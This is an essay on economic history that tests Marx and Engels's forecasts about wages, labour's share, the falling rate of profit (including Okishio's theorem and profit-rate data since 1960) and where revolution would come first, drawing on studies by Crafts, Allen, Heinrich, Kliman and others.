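Not every historian accepts that there was a pause. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) sets out estimates of how much real earnings rose between 1780 and 1840. Charles Feinstein's index, the source of the 12% above, gives the lowest figure. Allen's cost-of-living index raises it to 18%. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35%, and Gregory Clark 46.5%. If Clark is right, wages grew faster than output and Engels was mistaken even about his own time. Allen finds neither Clark's wage figures nor his output figures convincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two highest series to Feinstein's.

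Crafts accepts the pessimists' wage figures but disputes the conclusion. He first corrects Allen's estimate of growth in output per worker from 46% to 39%. His larger point is that dividing wages by the price of what workers buy gives their standard of living, but finding their share of national income requires dividing wages by the price of what they produce. If *w* is the money wage, *p* the price of output, *L* the number of workers and *Y* real output, labour's share is *wL/pY*, which equals (*w/p*) divided by (*Y/L*). British workers bought mostly food and lodging, but many made cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper fast.

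Between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 43.9%. Wages rose by 27.1% when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, but by 39.8% when adjusted for the prices of what they made. Workers' living standards therefore lagged behind output, but their share of income hardly changed. Some of the difference seems to have gone to foreign customers, who paid less and less for British cloth. A given amount of British exports bought far fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801.

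| Labour's share of British national income, % | About 1760–70 | About 1800 | 1840s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, 2009 estimates | 56.5 | 55.8 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Clark, 2010 | 58.4 | 57.7 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| Allen, 2019 estimates | 59.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 |
| Crafts | 61.0 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 60.2 |

Prices cannot account for the whole disagreement. Allen repeated his calculation in the money of the day, which requires no price index, and still found that labour's share fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But he used older estimates of national income. His own later figures, drawn from tables compiled at the time of how many families belonged to each class and what they earned, show a much smaller decline. The evidence now somewhat favours Crafts, and a large fall in labour's share looks doubtful even for the period that inspired the forecast.

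Profits took a growing share of national income on either account. In Crafts's figures, they rose from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, while land rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. The new industrial rich gained mainly at the expense of the old landed rich. Marx knew this conflict well, but he expected a different one to bring capitalism down.

### Why wages caught up

The end of the pause tests Marx's idea of the reserve army better than the pause itself does, because Marx expected accumulation to keep wages down. Allen argues nearly the reverse, that accumulation eventually raises wages. In his model, an invention lets each worker do more, which is like adding workers to the economy. If machines and workers cannot easily replace each other, capital becomes scarce, so its return rises and wages stagnate. Capitalists then save and invest part of their profits. After some decades there is enough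 capital to match the new techniques, and wages begin to rise with output.

If this is right, Marx correctly saw that labour-saving invention could hold wages back for a generation or two, but he mistook a temporary effect for a permanent law. On this account, capital accumulation ended the misery he expected it to deepen. But Allen calibrated the model to fit British history, so its close fit to that history is weak evidence that the mechanism was the real one.

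Crafts thinks there was not much to share out. Famous inventions took a long time to matter. Steam engines supplied only about 165,000 horsepower in 1830, and as late as 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making together employed just 13.4% of workers. Population also grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts calculates that, on past experience, this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was a good result. This explanation lends some support to Malthus's view of population, which Marx rejected.

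Marx's mechanism fits particular trades much better than it fits the whole economy. Handloom weavers prospered when machines made yarn cheap. Their numbers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. After the power loom arrived, pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 weavers were left by 1850. Farm labourers who lost their winter earnings to threshing machines rioted across southern England from 1830 to 1832. Generalising from these cases would produce an argument like that of *Wage Labour and Capital*.

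### Wages and shares since 1913

British real wages more than doubled in the sixty years before 1900 and rose several times over in the twentieth century, and other industrial countries had similar increases. Wages have also stalled or fallen for long periods. In the United States, the hourly pay of production workers, adjusted for consumer prices, fell from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s and did not clearly pass its old peak until about 2020. British real pay in the early 2020s was barely above its 2008 level. These episodes resemble Engels' pause and are a good reason not to assume that wages follow output automatically. But they began when wages were already at a level Marx would have thought impossible under capitalism, so the forecast of falling real wages was wrong.

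The forecast that workers' share of income would fall has proved somewhat more accurate. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) estimates that owners of capital, including land, received 35–40% of British income in the nineteenth century, 20–25% in the middle of the twentieth and 25–30% by the early twenty-first. Labour's share therefore rose for most of a century before it fell.

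The recent fall is widespread. In the United States, labour's share of business output dropped after 2000 to its lowest levels since the official series began in 1947. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2024 that workers received about 52% of world income, 1.6 percentage points less than twenty years before. As Crafts notes, several studies attribute much of the decline in rich countries to the automation of routine tasks and to cheaper equipment that replaces workers, which is close to the cause Marx named. The fall has so far undone only part of the earlier rise, at least in Britain. The forecast is partly right, since labour's share has fallen for decades at a time, but there is no sign of the continuous decline that Marx's theory implies.

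### Insecurity and degraded work

In 1891 Engels was sure of only one part of the forecast, that workers' lives would become more insecure, and for the next forty years he looked right. In the depression of the early 1930s about a quarter of American workers and nearly a third of German ones were unemployed. After 1945, however, most of western Europe had very low unemployment for a generation, and governments paid people who were out of work, ill or old. Unemployment rose again from the 1970s, but the destitution of the 1930s did not return.

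A partial remedy for insecurity already existed when Engels wrote. Germany had introduced compulsory insurance against sickness, accidents and old age between 1883 and 1889, and the draft programme he was correcting demanded that the state take over workers' insurance. He doubted that the existing German government was fit to run it. He accepted that organised workers might limit misery but did not say the same of insecurity, though unions and socialist parties later did much to reduce both. His forecast was partly right, for the period up to the 1930s.

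The claim that work would get worse is harder to judge, because Marx and Engels gave no measure of monotony or subjection, but some of what they wrote can be checked. They expected machinery to make skill worthless and to level wages downwards. Yet lower-middle-class families, many of them in new kinds of skilled and clerical work, already made up 15.4% of British families in 1846, up from 8.6% in 1798. American wages grew less equal in the late twentieth century, as graduates' pay pulled well ahead of everyone else's. Working hours in the industrial countries have fallen by roughly half since 1870, and employers there no longer replace men with children.

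Harry Braverman, an American who had worked as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers still broke skilled jobs into simple ones to control them, in offices as well as factories. Much factory and warehouse work fits this description. Marx and Engels's forecast is partly right about particular trades, but it is wrong about workers in general on the points that can be measured.

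### Whether misery moved to poorer countries

Defenders of the forecast often reply that workers in rich countries escaped it because capitalism moved the misery elsewhere. Marx gave this argument some support in *Capital*, where he described Indian cotton weavers starving when English machine-made cloth took their market. If capitalism is a world system, a fair test of the forecast has to include workers in every country.

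Evidence from recent decades counts against this reply. By the World Bank's current line of $3 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries, about 2.3 billion people lived in extreme poverty in 1990 and about 800 million in 2025, although the world's population had grown by more than half. The line is very low, and many people just above it are poor by any ordinary standard. Still, Marx expected misery to accumulate along with capital, but it has tended to shrink where capital accumulated. China accounts for the largest part of the decline, and during those decades it built factories faster than any country before it. Sub-Saharan Africa, which has attracted far less industry, has about a sixth of the world's people and about two-thirds of the extremely poor.

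China's relevance to the forecast is disputed because a communist party governed it throughout and the state kept control of banks and much heavy industry. But its poverty fell fastest after 1978, when the government let in private business and foreign investment, and hundreds of millions of people left farming to work for wages.

The reply is stronger for the colonial period. Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel, in *Capitalism and Extreme Poverty* (2023), used wages, heights and death rates since the sixteenth century to argue that living standards usually got worse when a region was drawn into the capitalist world economy. They date lasting improvement to the late nineteenth century in north-western Europe and the twentieth century in most of the rest of the world, and credit it to labour, socialist and anti-colonial movements. The early wage data are patchy, and other historians think most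 people were already very poor before European merchants and armies arrived. If Sullivan and Hickel are right, capitalism did impoverish many people until they organised against it, which is roughly the amendment Engels proposed in 1891.

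## Why Marx expected the rate of profit to fall, and what it has done

Most economists of Marx's time believed that the rate of profit falls as a country grows richer, but they disagreed about why. Adam Smith blamed competition among owners of capital. David Ricardo thought that a growing population would push farming onto poorer land, so food would cost more and employers would have to pay higher money wages out of their profits. In *Capital Vol. III*, Marx called the fall a mystery that all political economy since Smith had tried to solve. He argued that rising productivity causes it. Each firm buys better machines to raise its own profits, but when all of them do, the rate of profit falls for everyone.

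Many later Marxists centred their case for a final crisis on Marx's law of the falling rate of profit, because it seemed to show that capitalism erodes the profits that drive it. The world rate of profit has fallen slowly since 1960, but in Britain the rate rose during the decades when factories first spread. The argument that the rate must fall also depends on assumptions that Marx did not establish.

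### From more machinery to less profit

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for the rate of profit, s/(c+v), by v gives:

r = s/(c+v) = (s/v) / (c/v + 1)

The rate of profit depends on the rate of exploitation, s/v, and the organic composition of capital, c/v. If the rate of exploitation stays the same while employers spend more and more on machines and materials for each pound of wages, the rate of profit has to fall. Marx illustrated this with 100 workers who receive £100 a week and produce £100 of surplus value, so the rate of exploitation is always 100%.

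| Constant capital (c) | Variable capital (v) | Surplus value (s) | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £100 | £100 | 66⅔% |
| £100 | £100 | £100 | 50% |
| £200 | £100 | £100 | 33⅓% |
| £300 | £100 | £100 | 25% |
| £400 | £100 | £100 | 20% |

Marx thought the same change was happening across the economy, or at least in its key industries, and that his series of numbers showed the actual tendency of capitalist production. He wrote that the nature of capitalism made the fall in the rate of profit a "logical necessity".

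Marx thought the rate of profit could fall even if exploitation rose. In another example, he compared a less developed country, where £20 of every £100 of capital is constant, with a developed one, where £80 is. Exploitation is 50% in the first country and 100% in the second, yet the rate of profit is 40% in the first and 20% in the second. Profit is lower in the developed country because its organic composition is sixteen times as high, while exploitation is only twice as high. Marx gave no reason why organic composition should rise so much more than exploitation.

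Total profit can grow even as the rate of profit falls. Marx imagined a workforce that grows from two million to three million while constant capital grows from 4 million to 15 million. Total profit rises by half, from 2 million to 3 million, but the rate of profit halves, from 33⅓% to 16⅔%. He expected this combination to be normal under capitalism.

In the next chapter Marx listed six causes that work against the fall:

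- Employers make people work longer or harder, which raises exploitation.
- Employers push wages below the value of labour power, meaning what it normally costs to keep a worker.
- Machines and materials become cheaper, which holds down constant capital.
- Unemployed workers accept low pay, which keeps industries with little machinery going, and these have high rates of profit.
- Foreign trade brings in cheaper food and materials, and capital earns more in the colonies.
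- Shareholders in businesses such as railways accept low dividends, so these capital-heavy businesses do not drag down the average that other capitalists earn.

The same growth in productivity that is supposed to lower the rate of profit also makes machines cheaper and causes much of the rise in exploitation. When workers produce more per hour, they need fewer hours to produce the value of their own wages and to build a machine. Marx recognized this in chapter 15 of *Capital Vol. III*, Part III, where he wrote that these effects both cause the fall and slow it down. He therefore needed a separate reason to think that the downward pressure would be stronger.

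### The limit set by living labour

Marx's best reason for expecting the rate of profit to fall was that the length of the day limits how much surplus each worker can produce. Twenty-four workers who each give their employer two hours of unpaid labour a day produce 48 hours of surplus. If machines replace them with two workers who each work twelve hours a day, those two can produce at most 24 hours of surplus, even if they are paid nothing. Marx concluded that higher exploitation can check the fall in the rate of profit but cannot prevent it.

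This is the strongest version of the law. Workers add new value equal to v + s. Surplus value cannot exceed this total, so the rate of profit cannot exceed (v+s)/c, its level if wages were zero. If constant capital keeps growing relative to living labour (the hours people actually work), this maximum falls towards zero, and the actual rate of profit must eventually fall too, however hard employers drive their workers.

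A rise in c/v is not enough to make the rate of profit fall. Hirsch (2021), in *Marxism, logic, and the law of the tendency*, rebuilt the usual argument as a proof from four assumptions: c/v rises without limit, s/v (the rate of exploitation) stays below some maximum, wages are above zero, and capitalism cannot continue once the rate of profit drops below some minimum. Together these imply the end of capitalism, but Hirsch sees no justification for assuming a maximum rate of exploitation. If workers become ever more productive, the wages that keep them fed and trained can become an ever smaller part of what they produce.

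If constant capital stays at twice the new value that workers add, cutting wages from half of that new value to a tenth raises the ratio of constant capital to wages (c/v) from 4 to 20. But it also raises the ratio of surplus value to wages (s/v) from 1 to 9, so the rate of profit rises from 20% to 43%. The maximum rate of profit, which would be reached if wages were zero, falls only if the value of machines and materials grows faster than the hours people work, not just faster than their wages.

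Michael Heinrich, a German political scientist, argued in *Crisis Theory, the Law of the Tendency of the Profit Rate to Fall* (2013) that nothing guarantees that the rate of profit will fall. Marx compared the surplus from 24 workers with the surplus from two, but the rate of profit also depends on how much capital each group uses. If the 24 workers use capital that took 480 hours to produce, their 48 hours of surplus is a 10% return. If the two workers give 22 hours of surplus, 11 each, the rate falls below 10% only when their capital took more than 220 hours to produce. Each of them will certainly have more machinery, but engineers who can enable two people to do the work of 24 can probably also make machines with much less labour.

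Marx himself wrote that the value of constant capital grows more slowly than its physical quantity. How much more slowly is a question of fact, so logic alone cannot show that the rate of profit must fall. Economists can roughly check whether the ceiling on the rate has fallen, because it corresponds to output divided by the capital stock in modern statistics.

### Okishio's theorem

Marx argued that capitalists adopt methods that eventually make them worse off because the first firm to use a new machine gains. Its costs fall, but the market price still depends on the higher costs of its rivals. In his account, the rivals then copy it, the price drops, and all of them end up with a lower rate of profit than they started with.

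In *Technical Changes and the Rate of Profit* (1961), the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio examined the last step of Marx's argument and reached the opposite conclusion. He assumed that real wages stay the same and that firms adopt a new technique only if it cuts their costs at current prices. He proved that the rate of profit cannot be lower than before once competition has spread the technique and evened out returns between industries. If the improvement is in an industry that supplies workers' consumption, directly or through its inputs, the rate of profit rises. According to *The transformation from value determination to value realization*, the American economist Paul Samuelson had already stated in 1957 that technical progress, constant real wages and a falling rate of profit cannot occur together if capitalists behave rationally.

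An economy that produces only corn shows why. Farmers use corn as seed, pay wages in corn, and keep the rest as profit. At first, each unit of corn requires 0.5 units of seed and 0.25 units of wages. A new technique requires more seed, 0.6 units, but 60% less labour, so at the old real wage it requires only 0.10 units of wages.

| Per unit of corn | Old technique | New technique, same real wage | New technique, same exploitation |
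|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (c) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wages (v) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Profit (s) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| c/v | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| s/v | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Real wage (old = 100) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Rate of profit | 33% | 43% | 25% |

Farmers adopt the new technique because it cuts their costs from 0.75 to 0.70. The organic composition triples, as Marx expected, but the rate of profit rises from 33% to 43%.

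In this example, the ceiling on the rate of profit, which is the rate at zero wages, does fall, from 100% (0.5 on 0.5) to 67% (0.4 on 0.6). The actual rate can still rise because it starts far below the ceiling. As long as real wages stay the same, the ceiling also cannot fall far enough to force the rate below its starting point. A farmer whose costs are 0.75 would not switch to a technique that uses more than 0.75 units of seed, even if it needed no labour, and a technique that used exactly 0.75 units would have a ceiling of 33%, the starting rate. Under Okishio's assumptions, capitalists would therefore reject the methods that would make Marx's strongest argument work.

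### Profits fall only if wages rise

The last column of the table shows what happens if exploitation stays at 1, as in Marx's own table. Workers and owners again split the new value equally, and the rate of profit falls to 25%. Workers' real wage doubles because they produce much more corn per hour and still keep half of what they add. Farmers cannot avoid the lower rate of profit by going back to the old technique, because at the new wage it would cost 0.5 for seed and 0.5 for labour, leaving no profit.

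Basu and Orellana (2022) extended this result in *Marx after Okishio* to an economy with many industries but no long-lived machines. They derived conditions under which a technique cuts costs, leaves exploitation unchanged and lowers the long-run rate of profit. If at least one good sells far enough above the price its labour content would suggest, such a technique exists whatever methods the economy starts with. Marx's law and Okishio's theorem can therefore both be correct, because they rest on different assumptions about wages.

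The British economist Joan Robinson had already argued in *An Essay on Marxian Economics* (1942) that a falling rate of profit conflicted with Marx's other forecasts. He could get one only by giving up the idea that real wages stay roughly constant, she argued, and he seemed not to have noticed. In the corn economy, the new technique lowers the rate of profit only if real wages rise by more than 50%. Any smaller rise leaves owners better off than before.

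Marx's expectation in the 1840s that real wages would fall or stand still is incompatible with the law, because cost-cutting machinery would then raise the rate of profit. But the rate of profit and workers' share of the new value can both fall if real wages rise. If the real wage in the corn economy rises by 60%, workers' share falls from 50% to 40% and the rate of profit falls from 33.3% to 31.6%. A Marxist can therefore expect both relative immiseration and falling profits, but only if workers' living standards rise a great deal. Marx did not describe such a future, and workers whose pay has risen by more than half seem unlikely to join a revolution against poverty.

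### Replies to Okishio

Critics of the theorem have mostly attacked its assumptions. *The Okishio Theorem*, by the American economist Andrew Kliman, lists eight. They include the constant real wage, initially stable prices (so that inputs and outputs have the same price), and returns that become equal again after the innovation.

Anwar Shaikh, another American economist, objected to the rule by which firms choose techniques. He argued that firms compete by cutting prices, so they must have the lowest costs per unit even if this requires so much machinery that their rate of profit falls. Suppose a firm sells a product for £100. The old method costs £80 and ties up £100 of capital, a return of 20%. A new method costs £70 but ties up £200, a return of 15%. A firm that adopts the new method can cut its price to £75 and still make a profit, while its rivals lose £5 on every sale and have to copy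 it or close. This could happen in an industry with heavy equipment. But the first firm has to give up a 20% return to start cutting prices, and it is not obvious why its owners would do that unless they expected to gain control of the market.

Kliman and others developed a more radical reply, known as the temporal interpretation. Kliman and Ted McGlone published a first numerical counterexample to Okishio in 1988, and Freeman generalized it using differential equations in *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem* (1998). They argue that Okishio values inputs and outputs at the same prices, although firms buy inputs before they sell output. If productivity is rising, goods may lose value in between, and the firm still has to earn its profit on the higher price it paid for its inputs.

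The corn economy shows how much this matters. Under the old technique, a unit of corn takes one hour of direct labour and half a unit of seed, so its total value is two hours. The new technique takes 0.4 hours of direct labour and 0.6 units of seed. In the first season, farmers have bought their seed at the old value, so the seed for each unit of corn is worth 1.2 hours. Wages add 0.2 hours, making the outlay 1.4. The harvest is worth 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 hours a unit. Profit is therefore 0.2 hours, or 14% of the outlay, compared with 43% in Okishio's calculation for the same technique and real wage.

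If nothing else changes, however, the gap closes. Farmers buy the next season's seed at 1.6 hours a unit and earn 21%. The season after that they earn 28%, and the rate keeps climbing towards 43%. Continuous innovation could hold it down for longer. But in this simple economy, a steady fall in the value of corn would only keep the rate of profit below Okishio's. The rate would keep falling only if the value of corn fell faster and faster.

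David Laibman, a Marxist economist, defended the use of current prices in *Okishio and His Critics* (1999). Someone investing today pays today's price for a machine, and what an earlier owner paid does not affect the return. Another difficulty is that the low rate of profit appears only if the accounts are in hours of labour. If the money price of corn does not change, the farmer's books show a profit of 43%. Supporters of the temporal interpretation answer that economists should correct money profits for changes in the labour time a pound or dollar represents, but no investor makes that correction.

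The temporal reply identifies a loss that Okishio left out. Firms lose money on equipment when cheaper and better models make it obsolete, so a period of rapid innovation may reduce their profits. This is a good explanation of losses during technical upheavals, but a much weaker one of a decline lasting a century.

### Whether Marx kept the law

Marx never published the law himself, and the chapters in volume three come from a manuscript of 1864–65. Heinrich argues in *“Capital” after MEGA* that Marx probably gave up the law in the 1870s. His evidence comes from the complete edition of Marx and Engels's works (MEGA, from its German initials), which includes drafts that earlier readers had not seen.

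Marx last mentioned the law in a letter to Engels of 30 April 1868, though he often wrote about crises and the future of capitalism after that. In a long manuscript of 1875, he calculated how the rate of profit changes with its components and found that it could move in any direction. Several times he noted that it can rise even when the organic composition rises. Heinrich puts most weight on a note that Marx wrote in his own copy of the second edition of volume one. In it, Marx states that when capital grows and its composition also changes, the rate of profit rises for the larger capital. Engels printed the note as a footnote in later editions, but few people paid attention to it.

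Kliman, Freeman and three colleagues rejected this reading in *The Unmaking of Marx's Capital* (2013). The evidence for it is indirect. Marx may have stopped discussing the law because he thought he had settled it, and a table of possible movements does not show which one he expected. The note concerns larger capitals in the same industry, and a big firm can earn more than its smaller competitors while the average for all firms falls. Still, Marx had once considered the law one of the most important in political economy, and oddly, he did not use it to explain the long depression of the 1870s. He had probably become less sure of it, though he left no statement abandoning it. When Engels published the manuscript, readers saw only the confident version of 1864–65.

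### What the rate of profit has done

To measure the rate of profit, statisticians need a figure for the capital stock, which they estimate from past investment and guesses about how quickly equipment wears out. They also have to decide whether houses and government property count as capital. Estimates of the rate therefore differ a good deal between studies, and the trend within one study is more reliable than the level.

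The earliest long record goes against Marx's prediction. By Allen's estimates, the British rate of profit roughly doubled between the late eighteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth, while Britain was mechanising faster than any country before it. Marx wrote his account of the law just after this rise, in Britain, which was his main example.

Esteban Maito's *The historical transience of capital* (2014) combines national statistics for 14 countries and finds a long downward trend in the rate of profit since the nineteenth century, with a partial recovery towards the end. The series starts after the British rate had already doubled, which makes a later decline more likely, and only a few countries have data for the early decades.

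Basu, Huato and colleagues (2021), in *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019*, criticised Maito for weighting countries' rates of profit by output when averaging them. The world rate of profit is total profit divided by total capital, so each country's rate should be weighted by its capital. Suppose one country has a capital of 100, an output of 50 and a 20% rate of profit, and another has a capital of 300, an output of 75 and a 10% rate. Together they earn 50 on a capital of 400, a rate of 12.5%, but weighting their rates by output gives 14%.

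Basu and colleagues built their own series of profit rates from the Extended Penn World Table, a database of national accounts. The world rate of profit was around 14–15% in the early 1960s, fell to about 12% by the early 1980s, recovered a little and then drifted down again. They split each change into two parts, one from profits' share of output and the other from output per unit of capital. The figures below use exchange rates that adjust for price differences between countries.

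| Average change, % a year | Rate of profit | Profit share | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries with data, 1960–2019 | −0.25 | +0.38 | −0.63 |
| All countries with data, 1960–1980 | −0.70 | +0.20 | −0.90 |
| All countries with data, 1981–2019 | −0.09 | +0.32 | −0.41 |
| Same 25 countries, 1960–2019 | −0.52 | +0.27 | −0.79 |
| Same 25 countries, 1960–1980 | −1.24 | +0.06 | −1.30 |
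| Same 25 countries, 1981–2019 | −0.32 | +0.25 | −0.57 |

These are percentages of the rate itself, not percentage points, so a fall of 0.25% a year takes a rate of profit from 14% to about 12% in six decades. The rate fell faster in the 25 countries with complete data, most of which are rich. Basu, Huato and colleagues (2025) reported the same pattern in the journal version of the work.

This is the best evidence in Marx's favour. Owners took a growing share of output, which corresponds to rising exploitation, yet the rate of profit fell because capital grew faster than output. In the strongest version of his argument, the rate of profit cannot exceed output per unit of capital, which fell in both periods. But this does not show that Marx had the right cause, because capital also grows relative to output when an economy slows down and people keep investing much as before, and growth in the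 rich countries slowed after the early 1970s. The starting date also matters. Kliman has argued that profit rates were unusually high after the Second World War because depression and war had destroyed or devalued so much capital, so some fall from that level was to be expected.

Rotta and Kumar (2024), in *Was Marx right?*, tried to measure Marx's own categories instead of the usual ones. They used tables that record what 56 industries in 43 countries bought from each other between 2000 and 2014. Following Marx, they treated finance, trade, real estate and government administration as drawing on value produced elsewhere, not producing it. The rate of exploitation rose from 101% to about 113%, but capital rose more, from 763% to 892% of the wages of productive workers. The world rate of profit peaked at 13.7% just before the financial crisis of 2008 and was 12.7% in 2014.

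The movement fits Marx's description, but it is small. Rotta and Kumar divide exploitation by capital intensity, which gives a profit rate of about 13.2% for 2000, so the rate fell by half a percentage point over the whole period. The downward trend in the return on total capital is not statistically significant. Rotta and Kumar attribute this to having only 15 years of data, and accept that the period is too short to reveal a general tendency.

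Their comparison between countries fits Marx less well. He expected advanced countries to have more capital relative to wages (a higher organic composition), higher rates of exploitation and lower rates of profit. In the data, richer countries do have lower returns on total capital, but they also have lower rates of exploitation (75% in Japan, 216% in Mexico) and a lower organic composition in the industries that count as productive. Their returns are lower largely because so much of their capital is in finance, trade and property.

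A world average can also hide what happens in individual countries. Trofimov (2017), in *Profit rates in developed capitalist economies*, studied 21 rich economies from 1964 to the late 2000s, using an earlier version of the same database as Basu and colleagues. A series that wanders at random can appear to have a trend, so Trofimov ran several statistical tests to tell the two apart. Some of the tests allowed for sudden breaks, such as the oil shock of 1973–74.

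Only Canada, the United States and Portugal showed a firm long-run decline, of about 0.8%, 0.7% and 2.2% a year. Greece and Norway showed a firm rise, though Norway's probably owed much to oil. In eight countries, including France and Japan, the rate of profit tended to return to its historical average. In Australia, Ireland, Italy and Sweden it moved erratically with no overall direction, and in Britain and Denmark it moved erratically but drifted downward. The results for Switzerland and the Netherlands depended on the test. Trofimov concluded that no universal law of profit rates was likely to hold. The world average could still be falling, because the United States owns a large part of the world's capital, but Marx's argument should apply to every country that mechanises.

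The newest study also shows how much the result depends on the years compared. In *La ley del descenso tendencial de la tasa de ganancia*, López-Espejo (2025) calculated that the rate of profit in Spain fell from 13.6% in 1960 to 9.8% in 2024, and took this as confirmation of the law. But the organic composition of capital (c/v) was slightly lower in 2024 (6.63) than in 1960 (6.84). The rate of profit fell because the rate of exploitation fell from 1.07 to 0.75. Had exploitation stayed at 1.07, the rate of profit in 2024 would have been 14%, a little higher than in 1960.

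If the comparison starts in 1974, the result fits Marx's prediction much better. The organic composition was at its lowest that year, 4.38, and its later rise explains most of the fall in the rate of profit from 16.3% to 9.8%. López-Espejo relies on a trend line through all 65 years, which slopes upwards for c/v. The Spanish figures therefore support the law for the past half-century but not for 1960 to 1974, the period of fastest industrial growth, when the organic composition fell by more than a third.

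Marx's forecast of a falling rate of profit was partly right. The rate did not fall in Britain in the century before he wrote. It has fallen for the world as a whole since 1960, though there are many exceptions among countries and some doubt about the cause.

### How low the rate can go

A fall of this size is far from a final crisis. If the world rate of profit kept falling as it did between 1981 and 2019, it would take about 770 years to halve. At the faster pace of the 25 countries since 1960, it would take about 130 years. Nobody has shown what rate would be too low for capitalism to continue. Hirsch's proof requires such a minimum, but Marx gave no figure for it. A forecast that capitalism will end when the rate of profit falls to an unspecified level, at an unspecified date, is too vague to score.

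It is also unclear why a low rate of profit would end capitalism. Owners of capital compare one investment with another, so if returns are low everywhere, they may accept 5% where earlier generations expected 10%. If they reinvested all their profits, capital could still grow by 5% a year. In Marx's own example, total profit rises by half while the rate halves, so the economy is still expanding. A very low rate would probably mean slow growth and fierce conflict over wages and taxes, which could be politically dangerous, but an economy can stagnate for a long time.

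In chapter 15 of volume three, Marx argued that a falling rate of profit discourages new firms and pushes owners into speculation and overproduction, which end in a crisis. But he also wrote that crises are "momentary and forcible solutions". They bankrupt weak firms and cut the value of machines and buildings, so the survivors can buy capital cheaply and earn a better return on it. The volume's passage on the collapse of capitalist production also describes other tendencies that prevent it, and the word "collapse" is Engels's. Henryk Grossman later built a model in which capitalism does break down, but only by adding his own assumptions.

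The period since 1960 fits this account of crises fairly well. The rate of profit fell sharply until about 1980, through the recessions of the 1970s. It partly recovered after governments weakened trade unions and freed finance from many controls, then declined again much more slowly. Falling profits may have helped to cause the trouble of the 1970s, which in turn helped to restore profits. This is evidence for a mechanism that produces recurring crises and then repairs much of the damage, but it gives no reason to expect a final crisis.

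## The forecast that revolution would come first in the most industrial countries

If crises, poverty and falling profits were going to end capitalism, one would expect them to end it first where it was most developed. Engels thought so in 1847, when he forecast that the revolution would advance fastest in England. But revolutionaries abolished private capital in Russia, Yugoslavia, China, Vietnam and Cuba, none of which had more than about a fifth of its workers in industry. Marx and Engels had begun to expect a revolution in Russia decades before 1917, so they deserve some credit, though probably less than their defenders give them.

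### England fastest, Germany slowest

In October 1847 Engels drafted a programme for the Communist League, a small and mostly German workers' organisation. The draft, now known as *Principles of Communism*, is a list of questions and answers. In it Engels denied that the revolution could happen in one country alone. Because the world market had tied the industrial countries together, he expected the revolution to break out simultaneously in at least England, America, France and Germany. He thought it would then develop faster in countries with more industry and wealth, meeting the fewest obstacles in England and the most in Germany.

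The forecast was of one international revolution that would move at different speeds in different countries. "First in the most industrial countries" is a later shorthand for it. Engels named the countries and expected the revolution to move fastest in England and slowest in Germany, which makes the forecast easy to check.

One of Engels's two reasons for expecting this order was that workers could win power more easily where industry was more advanced. He reasoned that the proletariat grows at exactly the same pace as capital, because only capital employs proletarians, and that industry gathers them in large cities, where they notice their own strength. He thought proletarians were already a majority in England, so a democratic constitution would put them in power directly. In France and Germany, he thought they would need the support of small peasants and shopkeepers, and perhaps a second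 struggle.

Engels's other reason was that only big industry could produce enough for everyone, with something left over for investment. Until a society can produce that much, he argued, it will have a ruling class that directs production and a poor class that works. He and Marx had written in *The German Ideology* that without a great growth of productive forces, communism would only make poverty general, and the struggle for necessities would start again. A workers' party might therefore win power in a poor country and still fail to create the society it wanted.

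Within about three months, Marx and Engels had shifted the emphasis, writing in the last chapter of the Manifesto that communists turned their attention chiefly to Germany, which was on the eve of a bourgeois revolution. England had gone through its own in the seventeenth century and France in the eighteenth, when neither had much of a proletariat. Germany had a larger one, so they expected its bourgeois revolution to be a prelude to an "immediately following" proletarian revolution. This is compatible with *Principles of Communism* if Germany starts the revolution and England finishes it. But it introduced the idea that a late start could bring revolution nearer, because a country might already have modern workers while it still had an old regime to overthrow.

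Germany's bourgeois revolution came in March 1848, weeks after the Manifesto, and had failed by the summer of 1849. No proletarian revolution followed. Marx and Engels now expected outbreaks to start at the edges of the capitalist world, but they still treated England as the decisive country. *Class Struggles in France* calls a Continental revolution's effect on England the "thermometer" that shows whether the revolution threatens bourgeois society itself or only its political forms. As late as 1870, Marx wrote that England alone could serve as the lever for a serious economic revolution.

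### Marx turns to Russia

Marx had already raised a weakness in the plan in his *Letter to Friedrich Engels, October 8, 1858*, where he worried that the rest of the world might crush a socialist Europe. He supported this with his study of the China trade. Capitalism had only begun to affect China, the most populous country in the world. British and American exports there had barely grown in the ten years after 1847, despite the opening of five ports, and he thought China's small-scale farming would take an enormously long time to break down.

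In the 1870s Marx learned Russian and spent years reading official reports on Russia's economy. Villagers in peasant communes jointly owned about half of the country's farmland and periodically redistributed the strips among households. Russian socialists disagreed about whether the commune could lead straight to socialism or whether Russia had to go through capitalism first. The question was awkward for Marx because he had written in the 1867 preface to *Capital* that an industrial country shows a less developed one the image of its own future.

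After a Russian critic read *Capital* as a theory of the path that every nation must follow, Marx drafted a reply, the *Letter from Marx to Editor of the Otecestvenniye Zapisky* (1877). He insisted that his chapter on the origins of capitalism described only western Europe. His counterexample was ancient Rome, where free peasants lost their land, as English peasants did later, and large fortunes in money grew up beside them. But the Roman peasants became an idle mob, and Rome came to depend on slaves. Similar events in different surroundings had led to quite different results. He thought Russia still had "the finest chance ever offered by history to a nation" to avoid capitalism, but would lose it if it stayed on the course it had taken since the tsar freed the serfs in 1861. Marx never sent the letter, and Engels found it among his papers.

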